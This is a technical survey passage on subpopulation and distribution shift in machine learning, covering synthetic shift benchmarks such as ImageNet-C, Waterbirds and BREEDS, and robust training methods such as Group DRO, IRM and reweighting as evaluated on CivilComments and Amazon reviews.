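Researchers often test the same training methods on CivilComments and on MultiNLI, which Geva and colleagues called MNLI and split by writer. The usual MultiNLI groups are not based on users or identities. Each example has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples often used negation to create contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a negative word appears. It will make mistakes on pairs such as "The hall was empty" and "There was nobody in the hall".

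Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, test for this with six groups, formed by combining the three possible answers with whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first and contains one of these words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. After standard training, BERT was 82.5% accurate on average and 65.7% accurate on the worst group. It was at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples in every group, so it fitted the rare cases but didn't generalise well from them.

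A rule based on four words takes little effort to apply and gives the same result every time, whereas the identity groups depend on raters' judgement. But the rule covers only the words the researchers thought to include, and "not" isn't one of them. The answers are also less disputed than those in CivilComments, because Sagawa and colleagues removed examples on which the raters reached no consensus. CivilComments keeps comments on which the raters split evenly and counts them as toxic.

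Small groups make accuracy estimates imprecise, as in CivilComments. Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the data to put 30% of it in the test set, which should leave about 900 examples in the smallest group and a standard error of about 1.6 points. *UNMASK* (2026) uses the original development set, where the hardest group has 87 examples. After standard training, BERT's accuracy on that group was 62.1%, with a standard error of about 5 points. With RoBERTa, a newer model, three training methods tied at 77.01% because each got an average of 67 of the 87 examples right.

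A method that raises worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI has made a model less dependent on a few negation words, but this doesn't show that the model will work better for new people.

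## How do user splits differ from synthetic shifts?

Reviewers in the Amazon data already differ in how they write and rate, and researchers only choose which of them go into the training and test sets. In a synthetic shift, researchers create the difference themselves by altering inputs, composing new examples or withholding some kinds of example from training. Many of the best-known synthetic shifts use images, because it is easy to change a photograph without changing the object in it.

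### Three ways to create a shift

The simplest way to create a synthetic shift is to alter the inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, producing 75 altered versions of each test photograph. They discourage training on the corrupted images because the benchmark is meant to test models on unfamiliar corruptions.

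Colored MNIST alters images of handwritten digits so that colour is a good clue to the answer during training and a misleading one during testing. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the paper that introduced the IRM training method, gives the steps:

1. Label each digit 0 if it is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. Flip the label at random in 25% of cases.
3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but with some exceptions. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other part and only 10% in the test data.

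Because of the second step, a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour would be about 85% accurate on the training data and 10% accurate on the test data. A model trained the standard way was 17.1% accurate on the test data, so it relied mostly on colour. IRM reached 66.9%, and a model given only greyscale images reached 73.0%.

A second way is to compose new examples from parts of old ones. For the Waterbirds dataset, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest, according to *ExMap* (2024). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity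 Sets*, list the 4,795 training images by group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background, compared with 50% in the validation and test sets. After standard training, a ResNet-50 (an image classifier) averaged 97.3% accuracy on images with the same mix of groups as the training data, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

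The third way is to withhold subclasses. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) groups ImageNet classes into broader superclasses, such as "dog", and randomly splits each superclass's subclasses between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. The smallest of the four tasks has 17 superclasses with four subclasses each, and the one with the most subclasses has 13 superclasses with 20 each.

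Santurkar and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, but it is domain generalisation under Koh and colleagues' definitions because the test subclasses never occur in the training data.

Researchers also disagree about whether BREEDS is synthetic. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the images are unmodified, which would include BREEDS. But *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, a set of slides about WILDS by David, Kundaje and colleagues, lists BREEDS among datasets that don't focus on real-world shifts. BREEDS counts as synthetic here because, although the photographs are real, few systems would train on some breeds of dog and then encounter only others.

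### A comparison with the Amazon reviewers

| | ImageNet-C | Waterbirds | BREEDS | Amazon user split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 75 kinds of corrupted image | 4 combinations of bird and background | 68 to 260 subclasses, depending on the task | 1,252 training reviewers and 1,334 test reviewers |
| Is the cause known? | Yes, the corruption | Yes, the background | Partly: the subclasses are known, but not which visual features mislead the model | No |
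| Can researchers adjust the severity? | Yes, in five steps | Yes, through the group sizes | Yes, through the breadth of the superclasses | Hardly |
| Is there a known solution? | Yes, unless the corruption hides the object | Yes, ignore the background | Yes, people can do the task | No |
| Does it resemble real use? | Partly, since cameras do meet fog and noise | Very little | Partly, since systems do meet new kinds of object | Closely, since new customers keep arriving |

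A score is much easier to interpret when the solution is known. On Colored MNIST, a model that relies on shape alone can reach 75%, so IRM's 66.9% leaves only about 8 points to gain. Nobody knows the best 10th-percentile accuracy that a text-only model could reach across the Amazon reviewers, so DistilBERT's 53.8% could be close to it or far below it.

Santurkar and colleagues checked that their tasks were solvable by having crowdworkers do them. The workers saw images from two unnamed superclasses, then sorted new images between the two. They were only slightly less accurate on unfamiliar subclasses than on familiar ones. The best model was more accurate than the workers on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

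Of these datasets, BREEDS is the closest in design to a user split, because it picks the training subclasses at random, just as a user split picks reviewers. On BREEDS, the accuracy of standard models fell by more than 30% in most cases, whereas DistilBERT's average accuracy was only 2.8 points lower on unseen Amazon reviewers than on familiar ones. One likely reason is that 1,252 reviewers represent prolific Amazon reviewers fairly well, while a few subclasses are a poor sample of a category such as "dog" or "bear". Two people's reviews of kettles probably also have more in common than photographs of a poodle and a Dalmatian.

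### Isolating a cause

Koh and colleagues built WILDS because synthetic shifts weren't enough, but they still consider synthetic shifts important for developing methods. Synthetic shifts are usually well defined and affect one thing at a time, so they allow controlled experiments.

Each corrupted photograph in ImageNet-C has a clean original that shows the same object and has the same correct answer. If a model recognises the object in the original but not in the corrupted version, the corruption caused the mistake. Comparing two groups of reviewers can't isolate a cause in this way, because their reviews differ in many ways at once.

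Testing the same items twice also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 photographs right. After researchers add fog, it gets 60 of those 800 wrong but 20 of the other 200 right. Accuracy has fallen from 80% to 76%, and the standard error of that drop is about 0.9 points. With 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 different foggy ones, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and the researchers would need roughly four times as many photographs to measure the drop as precisely.

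Researchers can adjust the severity of a synthetic shift, so they can run a dose-response experiment, increasing the suspected cause step by step and checking whether errors increase with it. *SwordBench* (2026) reports such a pattern for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One kind of noise visibly reduced its accuracy from the third level of severity, and another from the fourth. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers can vary how often the birds appear on the matching background, using scripts that Sagawa and colleagues released. If accuracy on waterbirds in forests falls steadily as such images become rarer in training, while accuracy on the other groups does not fall, the background is very probably the cause.

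These experiments have limits when the shift is extreme. *SwordBench* leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object. The test then measures intrinsic difficulty, since training can't help a model recognise an object that isn't visible. In one of the two versions of Waterbirds that *AIM* (2025) uses, every training bird is on the matching background. The labels therefore fit the background as well as the bird, and the training data doesn't show which one the model should use.

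Adjusting the severity of a synthetic shift can also change other properties of the task. In BREEDS, broader superclasses make the withheld subclasses less similar to the training ones, but they also change how many possible answers there are and how many training images each has. Santurkar and colleagues therefore warn against comparing accuracy between BREEDS tasks. Stylized Meta-Album has the same problem when its number of groups increases.

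A synthetic shift can be simple enough to analyse without training a model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits of input, one for the digit and one for the colour. There are four possible inputs and 16 ways to label them, so researchers can calculate the accuracy of every labelling rule exactly. They can then check what a training method should learn, separately from whether a particular neural network learned it.

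Researchers can't control a user split as precisely as a synthetic shift. In a dataset of reviews, for example, they can train on fewer reviewers, which makes the training data less representative, but they can't make a reviewer 20% stricter and leave everything else about that person unchanged.

### Does robustness carry over?

A synthetic test is a useful substitute for a natural one only if models that do well on the first also tend to do well on the second. This is hard to check because better models tend to score higher on every test. In the tests by Hendrycks and Dietterich, ResNet-50 made far fewer errors on corrupted images than AlexNet, an older network. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), and corruption increased errors about as much for the newer networks as for AlexNet.

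Taori and colleagues therefore separated robustness from general accuracy. They first took 78 models with no special training for robustness and fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on the standard test. They then defined the **effective robustness** of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)).$$

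Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually score 70% on the shifted data, and those with 90% usually score 80%. A model that scores 80% on the standard data and 75% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, even though its score on the shifted data is higher.

The team tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. People classify the old and new photographs about equally well, so the new ones aren't just harder to recognise. Among the models with special training or extra training data, the correlation between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, which means that one measure accounts for about 6%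 of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to fool the model, the correlation was −0.05.

There were exceptions. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had positive effective robustness to small changes between neighbouring video frames, averaging 6.7 points in one dataset. However, they were less accurate even without the shift, and the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 without this training. One method that trains on artificially distorted images gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects. On most of the natural shifts, only much larger and more varied training data helped, and not always. At best, it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

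Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) were more favourable to synthetic tests in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They asked whether a better choice of corruptions would predict natural robustness more accurately. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, grouping two together if training on one tended to help with the other. They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared 21 models' results on these with their results on five natural test sets.

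| Corruptions in the benchmark | Average correlation with the natural tests |
|---|---:|
| 6, from two categories | 0.668 |
| 6, from three categories | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six categories | 0.716 |
| 12, from all six categories | 0.740 |
| 18, from all six categories | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.702 |

The variety of corruptions mattered more than their number. Six corruptions from six different categories predicted natural robustness slightly better than the 15 in ImageNet-C. Benchmarks that drew unequally on the categories were also worse predictors than balanced ones. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C had a higher correlation (0.857) than the balanced sets of 18 corruptions (0.785).

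Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 on ImageNetV2, while Laugros and colleagues found 0.857. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, but the measures also differ. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, which doesn't remove the effect of a model's general quality. They state that their 21 models had comparable standard accuracy, but these include plain versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose error rates on clean images were 30.2% and 23.9% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests. If better models lose less accuracy on every kind of shift, the raw drops will be correlated even when no specific robustness carries over. The 0.24 figure is therefore better evidence about whether a training method that works on corruptions will also work on natural shifts.

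The differences in correlation between the selections of corruptions are also small for a study of 21 models. With that many models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.38 to 0.87. Every benchmark used the same models, so some of this error cancels out when comparing them, but a different set of models could still change their order.

Both studies used image classifiers that are now old, and newer models might give different correlations. The evidence on text is thinner. Taori and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk, who compared synthetic and natural single-word substitutions and found limited transfer between the two. For images, Koh and colleagues mention that training with artificial blur helps with photographs that are really blurred, but that a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

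Robustness to a synthetic shift seems most likely to carry over to a natural one when the two are similar, as with blur, so tests on corrupted text may reveal little about how a model will perform on new reviewers. Typing errors and swapped words change the input without changing the correct rating, whereas a new reviewer may use the same words as everyone else and give a different number of stars. A model could be unaffected by typing errors and still predict that reviewer's ratings badly.

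### Changing who is in the minority group

Synthetic shifts can also expose assumptions in the way benchmarks define groups. Group DRO and similar methods prepare a model for changes in the size of each group, but they assume that the members of a group will be much the same in training and testing. Jo and colleagues tested this assumption by changing the smallest group in three datasets:

- In Colored MNIST, they rotated the test images in that group by 90 degrees.
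- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in testing.
- In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities in which the task is to recognise blond hair, the smallest group is blond men. None of them wore glasses in the training images and all of them did in the test images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, on the two photographic datasets before and after the change. LISA is one of the methods compared earlier on Amazon reviews. DFR retrains only a network's last layer, using balanced groups, and PDE starts training on balanced groups and adds more data in stages.

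| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Method by Jo and colleagues | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

On CelebA, the four earlier methods lost between 29 and 35 points. The results on Waterbirds are less clear, and Group DRO even seemed to improve, partly because the original dataset labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues corrected this error in their changed version. When they also corrected the original, Group DRO scored 94.1% on it, so the change in species lowered its score by 2.4 points. The Waterbirds figures for LISA, DFR and PDE still compare uncorrected labels with corrected ones, so they probably understate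 the drop.

The CelebA figures need caution too. Few blond men in the dataset wear glasses, so the test group may be small, and the variation between three training runs doesn't measure the uncertainty that would cause. Blond men with glasses could also be harder for any model to classify. A test-to-test comparison would show whether they are, but it would need enough of these photographs to train on.

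The new method makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each training image and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The permitted change is larger for smaller groups, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, it is about eight times as large as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This limited the damage on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy still fell by 18 points.

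The same weakness could affect groups of people. If most of the training comments in the "other religions" group of CivilComments-wilds were about Jews and a new site's were mostly about atheists, a good score for the group would be weak evidence of how the model would perform on the new site. Small groups of users carry the same risk, because the few people in the training data may not be typical of the rest. Jo and colleagues used only images and left text for later work because labels for the features that vary within a group are hard to get.

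### Synthetic users

Researchers could give a user split some of the advantages of a synthetic shift by altering the ratings of real reviewers. Suppose half of all reviews have five stars and a text-only model gets every one of those right. If the researchers pick 20% of the reviewers at random and change all their five-star ratings to four, the model's accuracy on these people falls by 50 points, and its average accuracy falls by 10. The researchers know the cause of the drop and can make the shift larger by altering more reviewers' ratings. They also know a solution, since a model that sees a few of each person's past ratings could learn who never gives five stars. Such a test would show whether a method can adapt to personal rating scales at all, but not how much real scales differ.

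A more ambitious approach is to simulate users with a language model. Researchers give it a description of a person, such as age, country and habits, and ask it to write reviews or hold a conversation as that person would. They can then change one part of the description while keeping the rest, and generate as much text per person as they like. With 1,000 reviews per person instead of 75, the standard deviation due to chance in a reviewer's score would fall from 5.2 points to 1.4.

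A simulated user from Kenya reflects what the language model has learned about Kenyans, which may be a stereotype. People who write little online are the hardest to simulate because they are rare in training data. If the simulator also labels the text it generates, it could build a bias into the test, like the one against the word "you" that Yue found. If the simulator and the model under test come from the same company, the text may be unusually familiar to the model, which could make its scores too high.

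Matching the average for real users is not enough to validate a simulation, because the simulation can still miss differences between groups. Suppose a system succeeds with 80% of real users in one group and 60% in another, but with 70% of simulated users in both. If the groups are of equal size, the averages agree, but the gap between groups is absent from the simulation. A proper check would run several systems on real and simulated people from the same groups and compare the gap between groups for each system. As with image corruptions, it should also account for the tendency of better systems to do better with everyone.

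## Can one model be trained to serve all users well?

Koh and colleagues tested several alternatives to standard training on both the toxic comments and the Amazon reviews. Each produces a single model that takes only the text as input and has to do well on every group. The alternatives raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14 points on the comments, but on the reviews they all scored slightly lower than standard training.

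### Four ways to change the training

**Reweighting** gives small groups more influence. Instead of averaging the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) over all examples, as standard training does, it takes the average within each group first and then across the groups:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \ell_g(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_g(\theta)$ is the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on group $g$, and $G$ is the number of groups. If the two groups are toxic and harmless comments, and 10% of comments are toxic, each toxic comment counts nine times as much as each harmless one.

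**CORAL** adds a training penalty when a neural network's features have different means or covariances in different domains. The features are the numbers the network computes from each text, which its last layer uses to make a prediction. The penalty discourages the model from relying on the peculiarities of one domain, but it can make predictions worse if some correct answers are more common in one domain than in another. For example, if one reviewer mostly praises products and another mostly complains, their reviews should produce different features, and making those features more alike removes information about the rating.

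**IRM** penalises features that would need a different last layer in each domain. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, give the quantity to minimise as

$$\sum_d R_d(\phi, w) + \lambda \sum_d \left\| \nabla_\alpha R_d(\phi, \alpha w)\big|_{\alpha=1} \right\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ produces the features, $w$ is the last layer, $R_d$ is the average loss in domain $d$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $\alpha$ scales the model's output up or down. The gradient is zero if no small change in scale would reduce the loss in that domain. Suppose the word "sturdy" is a strong sign of five stars from one reviewer and a weak sign from another. A model that relies on this word will be too hesitant about the first reviewer and too confident about the second, so both add to the penalty.

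**Group DRO** minimises the loss of the worst group. Yang and colleagues write the objective in two equivalent forms, which in the present notation are

$$\min_\theta \max_g \ell_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \ell_g(\theta).$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the sum is the model's loss on a mixture of the groups. This loss is highest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest loss, so the two forms are equal.

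Training only on the current worst group would be erratic, because a different group can be worst in each batch of examples. The algorithm that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019 therefore moves the weights gradually. All groups start with equal weight, and each batch brings four steps:

1. Calculate the loss $\ell_g$ of each group on the examples in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move.
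3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g \ell_g$.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Step 2 multiplies the weights by 1.105 and 1.649, and after step 3 they are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses are the same in the next batch, the weights become 0.31 and 0.69. The second group's weight keeps growing until the model has improved enough on that group for the two losses to be equal.

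### Toxic comments: balancing the labels does most of the work

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on the comments in seven ways, with five runs of each. Some methods divided the comments into two groups, toxic and harmless. Others used four groups, splitting each of those two by whether the comment mentions Black people.

| Method | Training groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (standard deviation) |
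|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | None | 92.2% | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Reweighting | 2 | 89.8% | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO | 2 | 90.2% | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Reweighting | 4 | 89.2% | 66.2% (1.2) |
| CORAL | 4 | 88.7% | 65.6% (1.3) |
| IRM | 4 | 88.8% | 66.3% (2.1) |
| Group DRO | 4 | 89.9% | 70.0% (2.0) |

Group DRO had the best result, 70.0%, but reweighting the two labels reached 69.2% without using any information about identities. The 0.8-point difference could easily be chance, since variation between runs alone gives it a standard error of about 1 point. The 70.0% is still often cited as a success for Group DRO.

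The researchers chose the four groups because, among harmless comments, a model trained with balanced labels was least accurate on those that mention Black people. They couldn't use all sixteen test groups because those groups overlap, and these methods require each example to belong to exactly one group. Reweighting the four groups did 3 points worse than reweighting the two labels. Accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some others, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

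CORAL and IRM also gave the four groups equal weight and scored within a point of plain reweighting, so their penalties seem to have contributed almost nothing. For both methods, tuning selected the weakest penalty strength tried.

All these gains came with lower overall accuracy. The Group DRO model with the best worst-group accuracy made about 3,100 more mistakes than the standard model on the 133,782 test comments.

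### Amazon reviews: even familiar reviewers don't benefit

On the Amazon data, each training reviewer is a group, except in label reweighting, where each star rating is one.

| Method | Familiar reviewers, 10th percentile | Familiar reviewers, average | Unseen reviewers, 10th percentile | Unseen reviewers, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 57.3% | 74.7% | 53.8% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO | 55.8% | 72.5% | 53.3% | 70.0% |
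| CORAL | 55.1% | 73.4% | 52.9% | 71.1% |
| IRM | 54.7% | 72.9% | 52.4% | 70.5% |
| Label reweighting | 54.4% | 70.7% | 52.0% | 68.6% |

The 10th-percentile scores for unseen reviewers are too coarse to rank most of the methods, but the averages are more precise. Group DRO made about 1,900 more mistakes than standard training on the 100,050 test reviews by unseen reviewers, and it showed no sign of helping the worst-served reviewers.

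Group DRO worked on the comments but not here. Koh and colleagues did not test the possible reasons separately, so the explanation that follows is inferred from the design of the two datasets and from the scores.

One difference is that the test reviewers don't appear in the training data, while the identities mentioned in the comments do. Giving extra weight to a difficult training reviewer helps a new reviewer only if the two have something in common. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Group DRO also did worse than standard training on reviewers who were in the training data, by 1.5 points at the 10th percentile.

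The number of groups probably matters more. With 1,252 reviewers, the Group DRO objective concentrates on the worst one, while the benchmark's score depends on the reviewer at the 10th percentile. About 125 training reviewers lie below that point, so a model could improve a great deal on the worst few without changing the score. The worst reviewers may also be people whose ratings are hard to predict from their text, in which case giving their reviews extra weight doesn't help the model learn. On the comments, by contrast, most of the badly served groups shared one problem, a bias towards the answer "not toxic", and a single correction helped them all.

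Estimates of each reviewer's loss are also noisy. The team trained on batches of eight reviews, so a batch can include at most eight of the 1,252 reviewers, and one odd review can raise its author's weight. Much of this noise should average out, since three passes over the data include an average of 588 reviews per person. Memorisation may be a more lasting problem. If the model nearly memorises the training reviews, every reviewer's training loss will be low, and the losses will no longer show which reviewers the model will serve badly on new reviews.

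### Do more reviews and comments help?

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether models could learn from the unlabelled text that they added to the benchmark. For Amazon, they used the extra reviews by the test reviewers, and for CivilComments, 1,551,515 extra comments. They tried four methods:

- **Masked language modelling** hides some of the words in the unlabelled text and trains the model to fill them in, before it learns the actual task.
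- **Pseudo-labelling** treats the model's own predictions on the unlabelled text as if they were correct labels.
- **CORAL** aligns the features of the labelled and unlabelled reviews.
- **DANN** has a similar aim. A second classifier tries to tell from the features whether a review is labelled, and the main model learns features that make this hard.

| Training | Amazon, 10th percentile | Amazon, average | CivilComments, worst group |
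|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled data only | 54.2% | 72.0% | 66.6% |
| Masked language modelling | 53.9% | 71.9% | 65.7% |
| CORAL | 53.3% | 71.7% | – |
| DANN | 53.3% | 71.7% | – |
| Pseudo-labelling | 52.3% | 71.6% | 66.9% |
| Extra text with its true labels | 56.4% | 73.6% | 69.4% |

None of the four methods clearly helped. It is not surprising that CORAL and DANN failed on Amazon, because the training and test reviewers were drawn at random from one pool, so there was little difference between them to remove. Pseudo-labelling can reinforce a model's mistakes. If the model predicts five stars for a reviewer who means four, it then trains on the wrong rating. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that masked language modelling did not clearly help because BERT's original training text was already similar to online comments and reviews.

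The first CivilComments figure, 66.6%, comes from a model trained with balanced labels. Koh and colleagues got 69.2% with nominally the same method. This 2.6-point difference is three times the one between Group DRO and label reweighting, so comparisons between papers need even more caution than comparisons within one.

The last row of the table shows how much a perfect method of labelling the extra Amazon reviews could gain. The researchers had the true ratings of these reviews and used them in training. This gave the model about 200 rated reviews by each test reviewer, so none of them was new to it. Even so, the 10th percentile rose by only 2.2 points, and the gap between the average and the 10th percentile barely changed, from 17.8 to 17.2 points.

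Ratings by other people helped less. Adding about 2.9 million rated reviews by reviewers outside the test set made the training data almost 13 times as large, but the 10th percentile reached only 54.7%. A shortage of reviews or reviewers therefore explains little of the gap, at least for DistilBERT. On the satellite images, by contrast, adding true labels raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7%.

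Later Amazon results are in the same narrow range. At the 10th percentile, LISA and the newer text model that Zhu and colleagues tested both scored below the 56.4% that DistilBERT reached when trained with ratings from the test reviewers. If a paper reports a much higher score under the name Amazon-WILDS, readers should check whether the model predicts all five star ratings and whether the evaluation treats each reviewer as a group. Merging four and five stars into "positive", for example, would count many of a model's mistakes as correct.

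### Which kinds of shift can training correct?

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues asked whether the success of a training method depends on the kind of subpopulation shift. They describe each input by its core features, $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the label in the same way everywhere, and its attributes, $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of label $y$ into three factors:

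$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The framework assumes that the first factor is the same in training and testing. The other two can mislead a model, and they give rise to four basic types of shift:

| Type | What is wrong with the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one label, but not in the test data | Most waterbirds appear on water |
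| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | Few comments mention Black people |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | Few comments are toxic |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are missing altogether | No photographs show a certain background |

One dataset can have several of these problems. Yang and colleagues classify CivilComments as having both attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Label reweighting corrects $P(y)$, which causes class imbalance. This is consistent with the large effect of reweighting on CivilComments.

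The team trained more than 10,000 models across the 20 training methods and 12 datasets. The methods improved accuracy on the worst groups for some types of shift but not for others. None of the datasets is split by user. Only three of them test models on attributes missing from the training data, and all three are image datasets.

The framework fits new Amazon reviewers badly, although a new reviewer could count as a missing attribute. Reviewers have personal rating scales, so no set of core features in the text indicates the rating in the same way for everyone.

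The study also examined how to choose among trained models. Researchers usually pick the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for those data. Yang and colleagues found that **worst-class accuracy**, the accuracy on the label the model gets wrong most often, worked surprisingly well without group labels. For toxic comments, this is the lower of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. It probably works there because the label accounts for so much of the difference between groups. On Amazon, it would be the accuracy on the hardest star rating, which may have little to do with which reviewers the model serves badly.

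Raising worst-group accuracy can also make other measures worse, including precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. Take 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic:

| | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Lower of the two accuracies | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 60 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 80% | 31% |

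Model B has higher worst-class accuracy, but more than two-thirds of the comments it flags are harmless. A site that removes comments automatically might well prefer Model A.

### Training without group labels

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, so several newer methods infer groups from the data. ProME, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, does this in stages:

1. Train a network briefly in a nearly standard way, and average the features of each label's examples to get a typical example, or prototype, of that label.
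2. Measure how much closer each example is to its own label's prototype than to the other label's.
3. Split the training data at the median of this measure. The half with low values should contain more of the examples on which the network's usual shortcuts fail.
4. Continue training with penalties, including the one from IRM, that discourage differences between the two halves.
5. Save several versions of the network, fit a new last layer to each on validation data with equal weight for each real group, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on those data.

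ProME still needs group labels for the validation data, but not for the much larger training set. With BERT, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on CivilComments, while the best earlier method in the paper's comparison reached 72.2%. The figures for earlier methods come from other papers with different set-ups, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The inferred groups may not explain the result. Wang and colleagues compared variants of their method that differed in the first four stages. On CivilComments, the variants' scores differed by about 10 points before the last layer was replaced and by 0.34 points afterwards. On Waterbirds, leaving out the penalties made no meaningful difference to the final score (90.7% without them and 90.3% with them). The new last layer can't fully explain the result, because the older method DFR also refits that layer on balanced groups and scored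 70.1% on CivilComments. Choosing among several saved networks may have helped, since it raised worst-group accuracy on the CelebA photographs from 86.9% to 89.3%.

Equal group sizes may not be the right target. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied data with two labels and one two-valued attribute, which makes four groups. In a mathematical model where the features for the label and the attribute follow normal distributions, training on equal groups gave 92.1% accuracy on balanced test data, but many unequal mixtures came within 0.3 points of that. Experiments with 343 mixtures on each of four datasets, including a sample of CivilComments, showed the same pattern.

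The mathematical model also indicates which group to enlarge next. From some very uneven starting points, using it to choose improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal group sizes. This could matter when examples of one group are expensive to collect. For CivilComments, however, the researchers used only two groups, comments that mention an identity and comments that don't, so the experiment doesn't show how to balance the sixteen groups in WILDS.

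Group DRO can work with inferred groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies it to TabPFN-3, a model already trained to make predictions from tables of data. TabPFN-3 compares a new row with labelled rows and takes a weighted vote of their labels. In a simulation with two large groups and two small ones, when the new row came from a small group, typically only 23% of the weight went to rows from the same group.

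The researchers clustered the training rows within each label and used the clusters as the groups for Group DRO. They retrained only the part of the model that adjusts the voting weights, which has 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the total). In the simulation, the typical share of the weight that small-group rows gave to their own group rose from 23% to 56%. On five real datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. Retraining the same part to minimise average loss gave 47.3%, so the gain came from the Group DRO objective, not the extra training.

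Results on US census data were more mixed. Average worst-group accuracy in predicting income within three states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. The test groups in all these experiments combine an attribute with a label, as in CivilComments, so part of the gain may come from correcting an imbalance between labels.

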